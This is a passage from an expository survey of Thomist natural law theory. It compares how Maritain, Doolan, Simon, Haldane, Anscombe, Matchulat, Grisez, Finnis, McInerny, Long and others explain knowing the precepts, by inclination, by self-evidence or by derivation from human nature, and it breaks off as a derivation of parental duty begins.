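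Doolan takes "inclination" in Aquinas's question 94 to mean the mind's natural capacity to form concepts, make judgements and deduce conclusions. A rational being receives knowledge in a rational way, just as wax receives a seal in the way wax can. On this reading, people are inclined to see that they should do evil to no one in the same sense that they are inclined to see that a whole is greater than its part.

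Aquinas does sometimes speak of the intellect like this. Haldane quotes his remark, in a commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, that the human mind tends toward the truth by a sort of natural inclination even when it does not see the reason for it. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge, Connatural* distinguishes knowledge that is connatural only in the way it comes about from knowledge through affective inclination, in which love influences what a person knows as well as how he knows it. The first kind includes the knowledge human beings naturally get from the senses and the easy judgment of a practised mathematician in mathematics. Doolan's inclination resembles the mathematician's ease, while Maritain had affective inclination in mind.

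However, the definition does not fit the passage it is supposed to explain. Aquinas's first rank of inclination extends to stones and his second to dogs. Neither can reason, so at these ranks "inclination" cannot mean a capacity for thought. Doolan considers the rational inclinations the most relevant, because only rational creatures have natural law. But Aquinas attaches precepts to all three ranks and says that the order of the precepts follows the order of the inclinations. If inclination were simply the ability to think, he would have had no reason to mention self-preservation or raising children.

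Doolan is more convincing when he explains why whole peoples have approved of things that natural law forbids. Like Aquinas, he treats a decision as the conclusion of a syllogism. A man refrains from killing another because it is wrong to kill one's father and the other man is his father. If he is ignorant of either premise, he may commit parricide. Doolan thinks that Caesar's Germans likewise knew that theft was wrong but were mistaken about the details, perhaps because they didn't count raids on outsiders as theft. He attributes the burning of widows in India and child sacrifice among the Canaanites to false principles learned from custom. Aquinas held that a mistaken conscience binds a person for as long as he has it, but does not always excuse him, since he may be to blame for his ignorance. A person can correct such a conscience, and so can a whole culture. Doolan therefore accepts moral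 progress in the more specific precepts but denies it in the most general ones.

Maritain would say the German raiders filled in a dim scheme badly, while Doolan would say they misapplied a clear precept. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, with theft punished at home and praised abroad, so the variety of customs gives little help in choosing between them. Doolan, not Aquinas, suggests that the Germans had a narrow notion of theft.

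### Inclination alongside reason

Turner Nevitt (2023) takes up the dispute between Maritain and Doolan in *Connatural Knowledge of the Natural Law*. He works out what Aquinas means by connaturality in general, then by knowledge through connaturality, and asks whether such knowledge has any part in knowing the precepts of natural law. He concludes that Aquinas's doctrine probably lies between the two interpretations. Connaturality, or inclination, seems to be one possible way of knowing natural law, and the use of reason is another.

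This conclusion fits Aquinas's example of chastity, in which study and habit both lead to right judgement. If the precepts of natural law are like this, Maritain was wrong to exclude reason, but inclination could still yield knowledge. On this middle position, though, Maritain can no longer decide whether a rule belongs to natural law by asking how people know it, because reason is a second way of knowing the same precepts. Nevitt says only that people can know the precepts by inclination, which leaves open whether most people do and which way of knowing comes first.

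Yves Simon, a French philosopher whom Maritain influenced, called the question of how people know natural law "formidable" and distinguished a "way of cognition" from a "way of inclination". In the way of cognition, a person traces a moral judgement back, step by step, to an axiom or a fact of experience. He has knowledge in the strict sense only when the chain is complete, and until then he has a more or less probable opinion. Simon thought that completing the chain could take centuries in some cases.

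People cannot wait centuries to decide how to act, so they also judge by inclination. They sense that an act is wrong but may find it hard to explain why or to defend the judgement to others. Inclination and argument can lead to the same judgement. In one of Simon's examples, people can know in both ways that cheating on a contract is wrong. Inclination comes earlier, but argument takes precedence where it is available, and only sound inclinations deserve trust.

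Maritain counted the inability to give reasons for a basic moral belief in its favour, whereas Simon saw it as a drawback that people accept when they have nothing better. Simon's version is easier to defend because it does not require treating a missing argument as a sign of truth. It also gives some protection against corrupted inclinations, since an argument can overrule them. That protection is weakest in matters that nobody has yet reasoned through, which is where people most need inclination. There a person can do little more than ask the advice of people whose judgement has proved good in other matters.

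### Haldane and Anscombe's generous person

Simon's division suggests that people know by inclination whatever they do not know by argument. Haldane thinks this is too simple. He says that would-be followers of Aquinas have quarrelled needlessly because they overlooked how many ways people could come to know moral facts. He uses "non-theoretical" for knowledge that a person has without inferring it and may be unable to put into words. He distinguishes three forms of it, which can overlap, and does not claim that the list is complete.

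| Form | What it consists in | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rational apprehension | understanding certain concepts and seeing how they connect | it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally; it is unjust to enslave a stranger for one's own benefit |
| Phenomenological identification | experiencing something as good or bad, usually through an emotional response | horror at seeing, remembering or vividly imagining such a killing |
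| Dispositional orientation | tending toward something or acting in response to it | a baby seeks the breast; a child seeks company; someone helps a person who has fallen, or closes the eyes of the dead |

Rational apprehension is close to what Doolan describes. A person who denies that it is unjust to enslave strangers does not contradict himself, since the definition of slavery does not include its wrongness. Haldane compares him to someone who refuses to think geometrically about shapes and angles. No observation would settle the matter for him, because he does not grasp the subject.

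Haldane finds another example in Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. The customer then owes the grocer money, and if she does not pay, then other things being equal she acts unjustly. Anscombe used the example to answer David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from facts, but Haldane uses it to explain how people know such things. They learn the connections between ordering, owing and cheating when they learn the words, without needing a theory of ethics. He adds that this is not knowledge by inclination either, because anyone who has learned the language well enough can know that the customer acts unjustly, whatever their feelings.

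Anscombe's lecture "Knowledge and Reverence for Human Life" describes a different case, a generous person whose reluctance to do something mean is itself a sort of perception that the act is mean. When he could easily leave a poorer friend to pay for dinner, he doesn't need to judge the act mean before he is reluctant to do it. On the usual view, the judgement comes first and causes the reluctance. If he later says "that would be mean", he puts into words what he had already expressed by refusing. Anscombe compares his reluctance to the revulsion that is sometimes part of perceiving something as disgusting.

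Anscombe's account is simpler than Maritain's, in which the intellect consults the inclinations and then judges. Her generous person consults nothing, so she need not explain how he reads his own tendencies. But a miser feels reluctance too, and a gift may seem as clearly wasteful to him as a mean act seems mean to the generous man. If the generous man's reluctance is a perception and the miser's is a distortion, this is because generosity is a virtue and miserliness a vice, and neither man's reluctance can establish that. Anscombe does not seem to think that people must rely on connatural knowledge alone. She calls it the most important sort of knowledge of human dignity, and Haldane infers that she recognised at least one other sort, which people reach by analysis and argument.

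Human dignity was the subject of Anscombe's lecture, and in Haldane's view she does not say how people typically express their connatural knowledge of it. He suggests some responses himself:

- revulsion at the sight of captives paraded naked;
- anger at hearing someone abuse a vulnerable person;
- covering a corpse.

He also cites Simone Weil's 1939 essay on the *Iliad*, in which she writes that anyone near us has a certain power over us simply by being present, and that men in war lose this power over one another. If people recognise human worth partly by responding to one another's presence, they can also lose sight of it when fear or hatred suppresses that response.

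This kind of knowledge seems to depend on having a body and emotions. Haldane suggests that someone who could not perceive might be unable to understand what is good or bad about certain actions, because moral delight and disgust seem to be directed partly at things we perceive. He does not suggest this about rational apprehension, which works through concepts, so of his three forms it would require the least of a knower very unlike us.

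Resemblance alone gives no reason to think that only human beings can know human goods. Anscombe comes near to saying that only like can know like when she explains that material things are connatural objects of our knowledge because we are material ourselves. Her husband, the philosopher Peter Geach, feared that this view was a remnant of an ancient idea, and thought he saw traces of that idea in Aquinas too. Haldane replies that Aquinas did not hold it. In Aquinas's theory of knowledge, the mind receives the form of the thing it knows, and it can receive only forms that it does not already have by nature. When Aquinas speaks of connaturality in the matter of virtue, he means that a disposition has become part of the knower's own nature, which does not require the knower to resemble what he judges. If only human beings can know human goods, it must be because the knower needs certain dispositions.

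### The attention account

Matchulat offers the attention account to explain what those dispositions do. He starts from Aquinas's statement that reason naturally apprehends as good everything toward which human beings have a natural inclination, and he rejects two common readings of it.

On what Matchulat calls the anthropological interpretation, a person first learns that human beings have certain powers and inclinations, and then infers what is good for them. Many traditional Thomists hold and defend some version of this view. Matchulat objects that Aquinas describes people as apprehending goods, not inferring them. He also points out that Aquinas thinks everyone knows the first precepts, though medieval peasants had no theory of human powers. Finally, he argues that practical reason belongs to someone deciding what to do, while a person drawing conclusions from the study of human nature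 reasons as an observer.

On the introspective interpretation, people discover what is good by looking inward and identifying their deepest inclinations. Maritain's talk of listening to a melody suggests this, although Matchulat doubts that it is Maritain's considered view. Matchulat objects that Aquinas does not say people apprehend their inclinations first, that most people do not examine their own psychology in this way, and that anyone who treats his inclinations as data must still take a further step to know what is good.

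The objection about ordinary people is weaker here. A peasant needs no education to notice that he is hungry or that he misses his children, and Maritain did not ask for much more reflection than that. The last objection is harder to answer, because a person who takes his longing as evidence that its object is good has made an inference, even if he makes it quickly.

In Matchulat's own interpretation, the inclinations work in the background, without the person thinking about them at all. Because human nature tends toward certain goods, people notice instances of those goods, such as food, company or an answer to a question, and find them attractive. The intellect abstracts a general judgement from these examples, for instance that preserving one's life is good. The person need not be aware of anything in this process except the resulting judgement.

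Matchulat draws on the psychology of selective attention, which shows that people automatically notice some features of a scene and leave the rest as background, partly according to interests they already have. He adds that people do not naturally attend to the goods of cats or frogs, nor do cats and frogs naturally attend to ours. He thinks Aquinas would explain this by the different natural inclinations of different kinds of creature. The inclinations also steer synderesis toward the experiences it needs to form precepts, so that people do not pick up the goods of cats by mistake.

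This account keeps what is sound in both Maritain's and Doolan's positions. The precepts are judgements composed of concepts, as Doolan insists, and the intellect alone makes them. Yet people would not make these judgements without their inclinations. Matchulat says the inclinations at least direct the exercise of the mind's powers, roughly by giving them an occasion to act. He leaves open whether they also influence the intellect more directly, through the will.

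His main evidence is a saying of Aristotle's that Aquinas often repeats, "as a person is, so does an end seem to him", meaning that a person's character and desires affect what he sees as worth pursuing. Aquinas usually applies it to virtues and vices, but in *De malo*, a set of disputed questions on evil, he also applies it to nature. There he gives a person's disposition as one reason the will may incline to one aspect of a good and not another. If the disposition that makes a thing seem good is natural, the will prefers that thing by natural necessity, as all human beings naturally desire to exist, to live and to understand.

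This passage supports an important part of Matchulat's account, the claim that a natural disposition can make something seem good to a person. But Aquinas is explaining what the will prefers, and he says nothing there about how people come to know general precepts. The steps from inclination to attention, and from attention to a general judgement, are Matchulat's reconstruction. He presents them as a reasonable account of what Aquinas would say, and points out that Aquinas elsewhere discusses how the passions affect attention. The comparison with modern psychology and the examples of cats and frogs are Matchulat's own.

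Considered apart from Aquinas, the account explains why people notice certain things better than it explains why they judge them good. Noticing something does not show that it is good, since people notice a wasp at the table sooner than the bread. Matchulat answers that the inclinations also "charge" things with attractiveness, or put them in a light that shows their attractive aspects. The explanation depends mostly on this addition, but he says less about it than about attention. A greedy man also notices money and is attracted to it, so attention and attraction together do not guarantee a sound judgment about what is good.

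Matchulat has an answer to the greedy man that Maritain could not give. He describes his view as externalist and reliabilist, meaning that a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable source, even if the believer knows nothing about that source. On this view, natural inclinations have a divine guarantee that greed lacks, so ordinary people do not have to sort their inclinations before they can know that life or friendship is good. They no longer need to find a test by looking inward, a demand that Maritain's account could not meet. The answer helps less when two sincere people disagree, since each may believe that his own judgement has the reliable source.

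For such cases Matchulat relies partly on philosophy. He denies that people can know the basic goods only by inference or only through inclination. He thinks they can also derive these goods by reflecting on human nature and on what goodness is, and he finds Aquinas doing this in various places. The derivation supports what people already grasp and explains why these things are good. Matchulat does not expect it to persuade many people in public debate unless they already have some natural grasp of the good in question. The passions, habits or customs that hide the good from them may have to be weakened first.

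This concession bears on what someone without human inclinations could know. People do learn what is good for cats, although their attention does not naturally go there. A vet works out what keeps cats well by studying what they are and how they live. An observer who lacked our inclinations could presumably study human beings in the same way and arrive at an accurate list of human goods. He would then know them as the vet knows the goods of cats. If the vet acts on what she knows, she does so from a motive of her own, such as affection for the animal or the wish to be paid.

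## How reason grasps human goods in new natural law theory

According to new natural law theory, people grasp the basic goods, ends worth pursuing for their own sake such as life, knowledge and friendship, directly by practical reason. They don't first have to work out what human nature is, the way a vet studies cats to learn what is good for them. Grisez laid the groundwork for this theory in his 1965 commentary on Aquinas, and developed it with the Oxford legal philosopher John Finnis and the moral philosopher Joseph Boyle. Maritain also denied that people reach the precepts of natural law by argument, but Grisez rejects his account in a long footnote to the commentary.

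### Grisez's objections to Maritain

Maritain held that natural law exists before people discover it. Grisez replies that for Aquinas practical reason forms the precepts of natural law, much as theoretical reason forms propositions. On this view, the precepts cannot be "unknown but waiting in hiding, fully formed and ready for discovery".

A defender of Maritain could answer that, on his account, the way human beings ought to function exists before anyone knows it but binds people only once they know it. Similarly, Grisez (2001) holds in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* that human nature comes before the basic goods in reality, because the goods fulfil it, although people know the goods first. Maritain and Grisez therefore disagree partly about whether to call this prior order a law. Here Grisez is closer to Aquinas, who says that animals, which have inclinations but form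 no precepts, have law only by likeness.

Grisez also argues, much as Doolan does, that self-evidence rules out Maritain's account of how people know the precepts, because understanding the terms of a principle requires concepts. But a defender of Maritain could point to Grisez's own example of a child who may grasp one self-evident truth about rust and miss another. People could understand the good of human life in the same partial way, well enough to protect their kin but not to protect a captive. Moral knowledge could then grow over centuries, as Maritain says it did, even if every precept is self-evident.

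The defender could add that people need inclinations to understand the terms. Grisez takes "good" to mean, at its most basic, what each thing tends toward, and someone who had never tended toward anything would presumably have trouble learning the word. These replies preserve a role for inclination, but they do not show that an inclination can take the place of a reason. If people see that life is good by understanding what life is, they do not have to check their inclinations to know it.

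Finally, Grisez cites a passage of *De veritate* to show that Aquinas recognises no intellectual knowledge without concepts. This is a fair objection to the version of the theory in *Man and the State*, which Grisez used, if Maritain meant there that people know natural law without concepts. It has less force against the version in which Maritain speaks of concepts "bound to" the inclinations, or against a sentence that Matchulat quotes, in which the intellect consults a person's inner leanings "in order to make its judgments". Maritain could stop calling the knowledge non-conceptual and lose little, because his main claim is about what brings the intellect to assent. He would still have to explain why understanding the terms is not enough to produce assent, so he most needs to answer the objection from self-evidence.

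Grisez also wrote the footnote because he thought Nielsen's attack on Thomist natural law showed how badly Maritain could mislead readers about Aquinas. The theologian Paul Ramsey drew on Maritain too, but he knew that the theory was not Aquinas's. Grisez nevertheless accepted Nielsen's main criticism, that nobody can derive a norm from facts about nature alone, or even from facts about what God wills. He therefore had to explain how people come to know what is good for them without deriving it from such facts.

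### From felt tendencies to precepts

In Grisez's account, before people reason about what to do, they already act spontaneously, learn from their senses and have tendencies that "make themselves felt". He thinks upbringing can shape these tendencies but must build on something already there. A teacher can bring a pupil to enjoy geometry only because the pupil is naturally curious and sees the point of getting an answer to a question. An infant learns to feel guilty when his mother frowns because he already wants to please her.

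A person can think about these tendencies in two ways. He can observe them, noting that he gets hungry and that food relieves it, and so learn something about himself. But when he asks what to do, he considers the same experience in the light of the first precept, that good is to be done and pursued, and the object of the tendency becomes a possible goal. Grisez describes practical reason as "the mind charting what is to be, not merely recording what already is". A factual belief is true if it matches the world, whereas a person makes a practical judgement first and then tries to make the world match it. Grisez's example is his own judgement that there should be more work on the foundations of natural law theories, which the world will match only if somebody does that work.

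The first precept requires only that a person act for some end that he can understand as good. It does not tell people which goals to pursue. Grisez compares it to a basic tool with which a craftsman makes all the other tools for a job. Even a wicked act meets the requirement, because a wicked man seeks some human good, although he accepts the violation of a more adequate one to get it. "Good" in the first precept therefore does not mean morally good. For example, a life saved by a morally bad act is still a good. People depend on their natural inclinations for more definite guidance, and Grisez adds the inspiration of faith.

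The last step is to grasp the objects of the inclinations as goods to pursue. On Grisez's account, a person sees by insight that food keeps him alive and that staying alive is worth pursuing. He does not infer that he ought to get food because he wants it, or that food must be good because human beings tend to seek it. Grisez denies that we conclude that we should do certain things "because they would satisfy our inclinations". In *Natural Law and Natural Inclinations* (1987), he quotes his own earlier remark that when we are hungry, we are inclined to eat and also know that we ought to, though this "ought" need not express a moral obligation. The inclination differs from the knowledge, since an invalid who has lost his appetite may have no desire to eat and still know that he ought to.

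### Curiosity and the good of knowledge

Finnis's detailed example in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) begins with someone who wants the answer to a particular question, such as how a clock works or what happened on the night of a murder. The person may feel little, and "having an interest" may be the best description of his state. If he thinks about it, he will say that it would be good to find out.

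He then comes to see something more general, usually without noticing the transition. Getting at the truth seems worthwhile even on matters he has never wondered about, and for other people as well as for himself. He begins to think of a well-informed person as better off to that extent, apart from any use the information may have. Finnis reserves the word "value" for a general form of good like this, to distinguish it from the particular thing that somebody wants. The man wanted to know about a clock, and he now understands that knowing about it is one instance of the value of knowledge.

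When Finnis claims that knowledge is good, he means that someone who says he is doing a thing to find out the truth has given a reason that makes sense by itself. A reader may think that it would be good to know the truth about natural law and that a certain book would help, and so decide to finish the book although it is tedious. Without the thought that knowledge is good, the reader would have only an urge to read on. Finnis does not mean that knowledge is the highest good, that anyone has a moral duty to seek it, or that all truths are equally worth knowing. He thinks, for example, that it matters more whether the arguments in his book are sound than how many milligrams of ink went into a copy.

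Finnis denies that the person infers the value of knowledge from his desire for it. The desire would not show that knowledge is good even if all human beings shared it, or if it were part of the deep structure of the mind. Finnis also denies that knowledge would lose its value if curiosity were a form of sexuality, as some psychologists hold. We have to look at their evidence to find out whether they are right, and even if they are, the origin of an urge does not settle whether its object is worth having.

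However, he lists what a person needs before they can see the value of knowledge. They must have experienced the urge to question, grasped how answers relate to questions and understood that knowledge consists of correct answers. They must also realise that there are further questions, and that other people could enjoy getting them right. A newborn child presumably has had none of this experience, so the principle is not innate.

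Grisez describes the same change in children. A small child asks questions spontaneously, before he is able to deliberate, and becomes aware of asking, of being able to ask, of being inclined to ask and of the knowledge he gets. From these, which Grisez calls the data, the child gains the insight that knowledge of truth is a good to be pursued. The insight goes beyond the data because it is general. It also concerns something the child could bring about by his own choices, whereas a scientist's insight concerns what is already so.

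Reason needs different data to grasp some goods. Grisez calls life, knowledge, aesthetic experience and skilled performance "substantive" goods, because a person's health or knowledge does not itself include any choices. He calls friendship, inner consistency and religion "reflexive" goods, which are forms of harmony that exist partly through the choices of the people who share in them. A child can therefore discover reflexive goods only after he has begun to choose, and Grisez thinks he usually discovers them when harmony is missing. Grisez remembers playing as a small boy with samples of a product his father sold, though his father had told him not to. His father took the samples back gently, without scolding him. The boy saw that his father was sad, and understood that harmony with other people, and especially with his father, was something to safeguard.

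Grisez tells this story to illustrate an insight of reason, but the boy's insight depends largely on his love for his father. A child who did not mind his father's sadness would have had the same facts but probably would not have drawn the same lesson. Maritain could use the story as an example of knowledge by inclination.

### Self-evident goods and moral rules

Knowledge is the only good for which Finnis has an argument against people who deny that it is one. Someone who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having must think the assertion is worth making because it is true. He therefore treats truth as worth having, which undermines his position. Finnis says this does not prove that knowledge is a good, since the principle still cannot be demonstrated. The argument may not even do all he wants, because he needs the doubter to value truth for its own sake, and the doubter could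 think the truth worth stating only because it is useful, perhaps to spare his friends years of pointless study. For the other goods, Finnis simply asks his readers whether they find each of them good in itself.

Maritain and Finnis agree that nobody can demonstrate the most basic principles, but only Maritain treats this as a point in the principles' favour. For Finnis, a belief that does not follow from anything else may be self-evident or may simply lack justification. A strong feeling of certainty does not show which, because people rely on self-evident principles to decide which feelings to trust. Finnis's view improves on Maritain's because it does not count the difficulty of defending an inherited prejudice as support for it.

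The range of possibly self-evident beliefs is also smaller. Finnis claims self-evidence for judgements that certain things are good, which he does not count as moral judgements. A slaveholder's conviction that some people are natural servants is a belief about how to treat people, so it cannot count as a basic principle, however firmly he holds it. The drawback is that the rule against killing is not a basic principle either. Maritain thought people knew that rule by inclination, but new natural lawyers start only from the good of life and need further reasoning to show that nobody may kill the innocent. Finnis thinks Aquinas never adequately explained how specific moral rules connect with the self-evident principles. To connect them, Grisez gives a principle in his 1987 article that one ought to choose only what is compatible with a will toward "integral human fulfillment", his name for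 the end to which all people ought to direct their choices.

Another difficulty is that the lists of goods vary. Grisez acknowledges that he and Finnis have given slightly different lists in different works. In 1980 Finnis wondered whether to include having children under the good of life, whereas in 2001 Grisez treats marriage, typically fulfilled in parenthood, as a basic good of its own. The goods are supposed to be self-evident, but Finnis says that people can be guided by a self-evident principle without putting it into words, and may put it badly when they try. Scientists, for instance, prefer simple and successful theories to clumsy ones, though most have never formulated this as a principle. This is a fair defence of disagreement about a principle's wording, but it works less well for marriage, where people disagree about whether there is a separate good at all.

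### Knowing before willing

In his 1965 commentary, Grisez says that no act of the will comes before the first principles of practical reason. Douglas Flippen challenged this in a 1986 article in *The New Scholasticism*. Both agreed that someone who chooses means already wills an end, and must know an end to will it. They disagreed about what kind of knowledge this is. Flippen thought it was theoretical, because reason is practical only about what people can make or do, and people do not make their natural ends. On his view, a person must first learn what human beings are and what would perfect them, and reason becomes practical only when the person wills an end and looks for ways to reach it.

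Grisez answers that one can consider a natural end in two ways. Knowledge perfects human beings by nature, and since nobody brings this fact about, it is a matter for theory. But a person comes to know something through his own acts and choices. Human beings reach their natural ends only by acting for them, so they must be aware of these ends as reasons to act. The knowledge that first leads them to act therefore already presents the end as something to be realised or shared in, and Grisez calls such knowledge practical.

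Grisez argues that Aquinas's text supports him, because in question 94 Aquinas describes the precepts as self-evident principles of practical reason, while Flippen's reading makes them depend on theoretical knowledge of human nature. Flippen had also cited Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *De anima*, where, in English translation, practical reason starts from "an object of desire", which suggests that desire comes first. Grisez points out that Aquinas's word, "appetible", means something that a person can desire, whether or not he desires it yet.

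Flippen also cited Aquinas's statement that the intellect moves nothing except through appetite. Grisez accepts this but takes it to be about getting things done. Someone who tells himself to act has already made a choice. He chose after deliberating, he deliberated because he wanted some end, and he wanted the end because he already knew it to be good. The sequence therefore begins with practical knowledge. Grisez made a related point in 1965 against Nielsen's view that a decision is what makes a thought practical. If that were so, he says, a person's first decision would be made for no reason.

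Grisez is right about the word "appetible", but the text still leaves open whether some tendency comes before the knowledge, because what a person can desire may depend on what he already tends toward. Grisez's own theory requires that some tendencies do come first, since it holds that reason starts from tendencies people feel. He also says that the natural inclination of the will follows natural knowledge. The two claims are consistent if he means different inclinations. Matchulat explains that, for Aquinas, each power of the soul has its own natural inclination, as sight is inclined to seeing and the intellect to truth. Curiosity could then belong to the intellect and precede any wish of the will.

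Grisez argues that a person cannot will a good until he knows it, which means that a person cannot first learn that friendship is good by loving it with his will. Such love might still sharpen his judgement later, as the habit of chastity sharpens the chaste man's. Maritain could accept this, because his essential inclinations are tendencies of human nature and he does not describe them as acts of will. He and Grisez therefore disagree about what these earlier tendencies do for the intellect.

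### What inclination still contributes

Matchulat uses "inclinationism" for the view that people know the basic goods directly, with some help from their inclinations. He attributes this view to the new natural lawyers Grisez, Finnis and Robert George, and also to Maritain, who did not belong to their school. On this classification, the dispute in Grisez's footnote is between two versions of inclinationism, and both have to explain how inclinations help.

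Grisez distinguishes human goods from inclinations. Flippen had written that Grisez "discovers the fundamental human goods from our basic human inclinations", and Grisez complains that Flippen virtually merges the two. Neither Grisez nor Finnis counts honour, wealth, pleasure or power as a basic good, although people pursue all of them. Even so, Grisez says in the commentary that the natural inclinations determine which patterns of action are possible for human beings, and that nobody can act for the sake of something if he has "no basis for affinity in his inclinations". In a passage that Matchulat quotes, Finnis writes that practical reasoning begins by "experiencing one's nature, so to speak, from the inside".

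Grisez and Finnis both deny that inclinations serve as evidence that certain things are good, although Grisez's talk of "data" can suggest that they do. Inclinations can be compared to a drawing in geometry. A pupil may need a drawing to see that a diagonal cuts a square into two equal halves, but the drawing is not a premise, and he would not give up the result on learning that the lines were crooked. Finnis similarly says that the psychological origins of curiosity do not affect the value of knowledge.

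Someone who grasps the good of knowledge has to understand what it is to want an answer and get it, and he learns this from his own curiosity. The inclinations are therefore more than triggers for grasping a good. "Precondition" is the best word for what Grisez and Finnis describe, but it covers two different requirements. Grisez's remark about affinity concerns what people can act for. In the 2001 paper he likewise says that possibilities do not emerge as options for choice unless a person has some emotional motive. Finnis's list of what someone must have experienced concerns what people can know.

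Finnis says that someone who feels no curiosity at the moment still has to admit that knowledge is better than ignorance, although they probably will not look anything up. Past curiosity therefore seems to be enough to recognize that knowledge is good.

Matchulat complains that Finnis leaves the relation between inclinations and goods ambiguous. Finnis denies that people infer the goods, but he also says that they first experience an inclination and then grasp a value. Matchulat suspects that this step amounts to reasoning after all, and he thinks the trouble arises because Finnis takes an inclination to be something felt. The suspicion is not well founded, because the pupil also looks at the drawing first and then sees the truth without inferring anything from the drawing. Finnis also allows that people often raise questions without any particular feeling.

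Matchulat has a better point when he says that inclinationists in general do not explain precisely how the inclinations relate to the goods. People feel resentment as well as curiosity, and neither Grisez nor Finnis says what in the experience leads reason to find a good in curiosity but not in resentment. Grisez's method for identifying the basic goods is to keep asking people why they acted until they have no further reasons to give. A man who has taken revenge may finally say that he wanted to restore peace with his neighbours, which is a reason of the right kind. He may also say that it felt good, which Grisez would call an emotional motive and not a reason. Someone who disagrees has no further test to apply, so telling reasons from emotional motives depends on whether people see the point of an action when they think about it.

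Some Thomists think the theory gives too little weight to human nature. *Natural Law and Natural Rights and the Negation of the Objective Priority* (2020) objects that the theory's "not inferred" claim may be true only as a point of logic that leaves out how human nature as a whole is ordered to its ends. In *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, Finnis and Grisez (1981) had told another critic, Ralph McInerny, that he misunderstood their theories and judged their reading of Aquinas against his own.

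Finnis allows that people can learn about goods from sources other than their own inclinations. Surveys of anthropological research, he reports, found that every society wants some justification for killing, forbids some form of incest, educates its young and treats its dead differently from its rubbish. Maritain used such agreement to identify the genuine inclinations. Finnis thinks nobody can infer a value from the agreement, but he uses it to remind readers of possibilities that they can then judge for themselves. The lives of Socrates and Galileo can likewise show someone with little curiosity how much there is in a life of inquiry. But all these readers have been curious at some time, and Finnis does not say what such examples could teach someone who never had been.

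## Deriving natural law from knowledge of human nature

Many Thomists think people learn what is good for them by learning what human beings are and seeing what would complete a being of that kind. Mark Murphy calls this view derivationism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002, revised 2025). If this view is right, someone who had never been curious might still find out that knowledge is good for human beings.

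The account relies on Aquinas's idea that the good of a thing is whatever completes it. What is good for an oak, a dog or a human being therefore depends on what kind of thing it is. Murphy thinks that anyone who accepts this will find it hard to rule out derivation entirely. If human nature explains why friendship is good for us, someone who understood human nature well enough should be able to work out that friendship is good. Grisez and Finnis agree that the basic goods fulfil human nature, but they deny that practical reason starts from that fact. Oderberg (2020), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, therefore calls their approach "agent-centered", in contrast to a "world-centered" one.

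### McInerny on facts and norms

Finnis wrote that the first principles of natural law "are not inferred from facts." In his 1980 paper *The Principles of Natural Law*, Ralph McInerny found "a certain dated charm" in this strict separation of facts from values. If Grisez is right, there is something illicit in passing from "Wheaties are good for you" to "You ought to eat Wheaties". Yet people readily conclude from the fact that Joe weighs 250 pounds that he ought to go on a diet. A critic will say that they are relying on an unstated premise, that it is unhealthy to be overweight, which is already a value judgement. McInerny doubts that this premise is so easy to classify. He quotes Philip Devine, who thinks that "tuberculosis is a disease" does not fit comfortably among either facts or norms.

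McInerny's more serious objection is that Grisez and Finnis often treat "Knowledge is good for man" as a metaphysical truth that has nothing to do with practice. For Aquinas, "good" means what things seek because it completes them, so McInerny concludes that the precept "Knowledge ought to be pursued" rests on the truth that knowledge is good for man.

The example of Joe shows that people move easily between facts and norms, but not that they can do so without a practical starting point. Most people assume that Joe wants to be healthy. A sumo wrestler of the same weight could accept the medical premise and still see no reason to diet. The point about "good" is harder to answer, because it concerns ends that people have by nature and cannot give up the way a wrestler can give up his health.

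Finnis also argues that people cannot have derived the first precepts, because Aquinas calls them self-evident. Michael Pakaluk (2013), in *Some Observations on Natural Law*, replies that even Aquinas's example of a self-evident proposition about angels and place is self-evident only to people who already know that angels have no bodies. Whether they have bodies was disputed in Aquinas's day, and he needed a good deal of theory to settle it. For Pakaluk, "self-evident" means only that nobody needs a middle term to connect the subject with the predicate, and a person may need much prior knowledge to understand the terms. Once people know that human life is good, they see at once that they should protect it, but Pakaluk thinks they know it is good through theoretical reason. His reply shows that self-evidence and derivation are compatible, but Finnis can still say that people grasp the goodness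 of life directly through practical reason.

### How explicit the knowledge has to be

Steven Long, a Thomist at Ave Maria University, argues in *Natural Law and Natural Rights and the Negation of the Objective Priority* that all practical knowledge derives from earlier theoretical knowledge. Aquinas says the practical intellect knows truth as the theoretical intellect does, and differs only in directing what it knows to action. A craftsman may understand how to make something without intending to make it, and his knowledge becomes practical when he applies it. Nobody can desire or intend what he does not know. Long concludes, as Flippen had against Grisez, that a person's first knowledge of any good is theoretical.

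Long considers an objection drawn from the Dominican Serge-Thomas Bonino, who says that knowing what a house is differs from knowing it as something to build. On this view the difference lies in the knowledge itself, whatever the person later decides to do with it. Long replies that "practical" can describe either the subject matter or a person's purpose in thinking about it. Someone may study ethics only to understand it, and a publicist may learn about the number pi only to advertise a maths club's celebration. Long thinks the sense that concerns purpose is more basic, and that in this sense theoretical knowledge always comes first.

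He is probably right, but the conclusion follows almost from the definition. If knowledge becomes practical only when someone intends to act on it, a child's insight that answers are worth having counts as theoretical until the child intends to look for one. Long has shown that people know a good before they want it, and Grisez accepts this, but it does not follow that they must know human nature before they know the good.

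In Long's account, people can know natural law without a theory of human nature. He says that the mind grasps the first precept immediately, given natural knowledge people already have. He adds that people reason naturally about God before anyone works out philosophical proofs, just as they use a natural logic before anyone develops logic as a subject. McInerny likewise describes natural law as directives that people can easily formulate for themselves, and the speakers in his example leave the premise about Joe's health unstated.

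Steven Jensen gives this knowledge a more explicit structure in *Knowing the Natural Law* (2015), where he describes "the journey from 'is' to 'ought'". According to the New Blackfriars review of the book, people first observe that they have natural inclinations. They recognise the objects of these inclinations as ends, think them good and desire them, but the desires are too imperfect to move them to act. They then relate the objects to the ultimate end of human beings. Their knowledge becomes fully practical when they see that a particular course of action will achieve that end in the present circumstances.

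For Jensen, people know their natural inclinations, whereas in Matchulat's attention account the inclinations work unnoticed. This knowledge can still begin simply, because Jensen thinks people grasp natural inclinations when they recognise an effect as the effect of some agent. Its final stage is more demanding, since he holds that every moral action must be directed to union with God in the afterlife. The reviewer of *Knowing the Natural Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Jensen jumps from philosophy to theology.

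### A derivation of parental duty

The duty of parents to care for their children makes a good test, because the facts are familiar and Aquinas names the raising of offspring among the natural inclinations. A derivation might run as follows:

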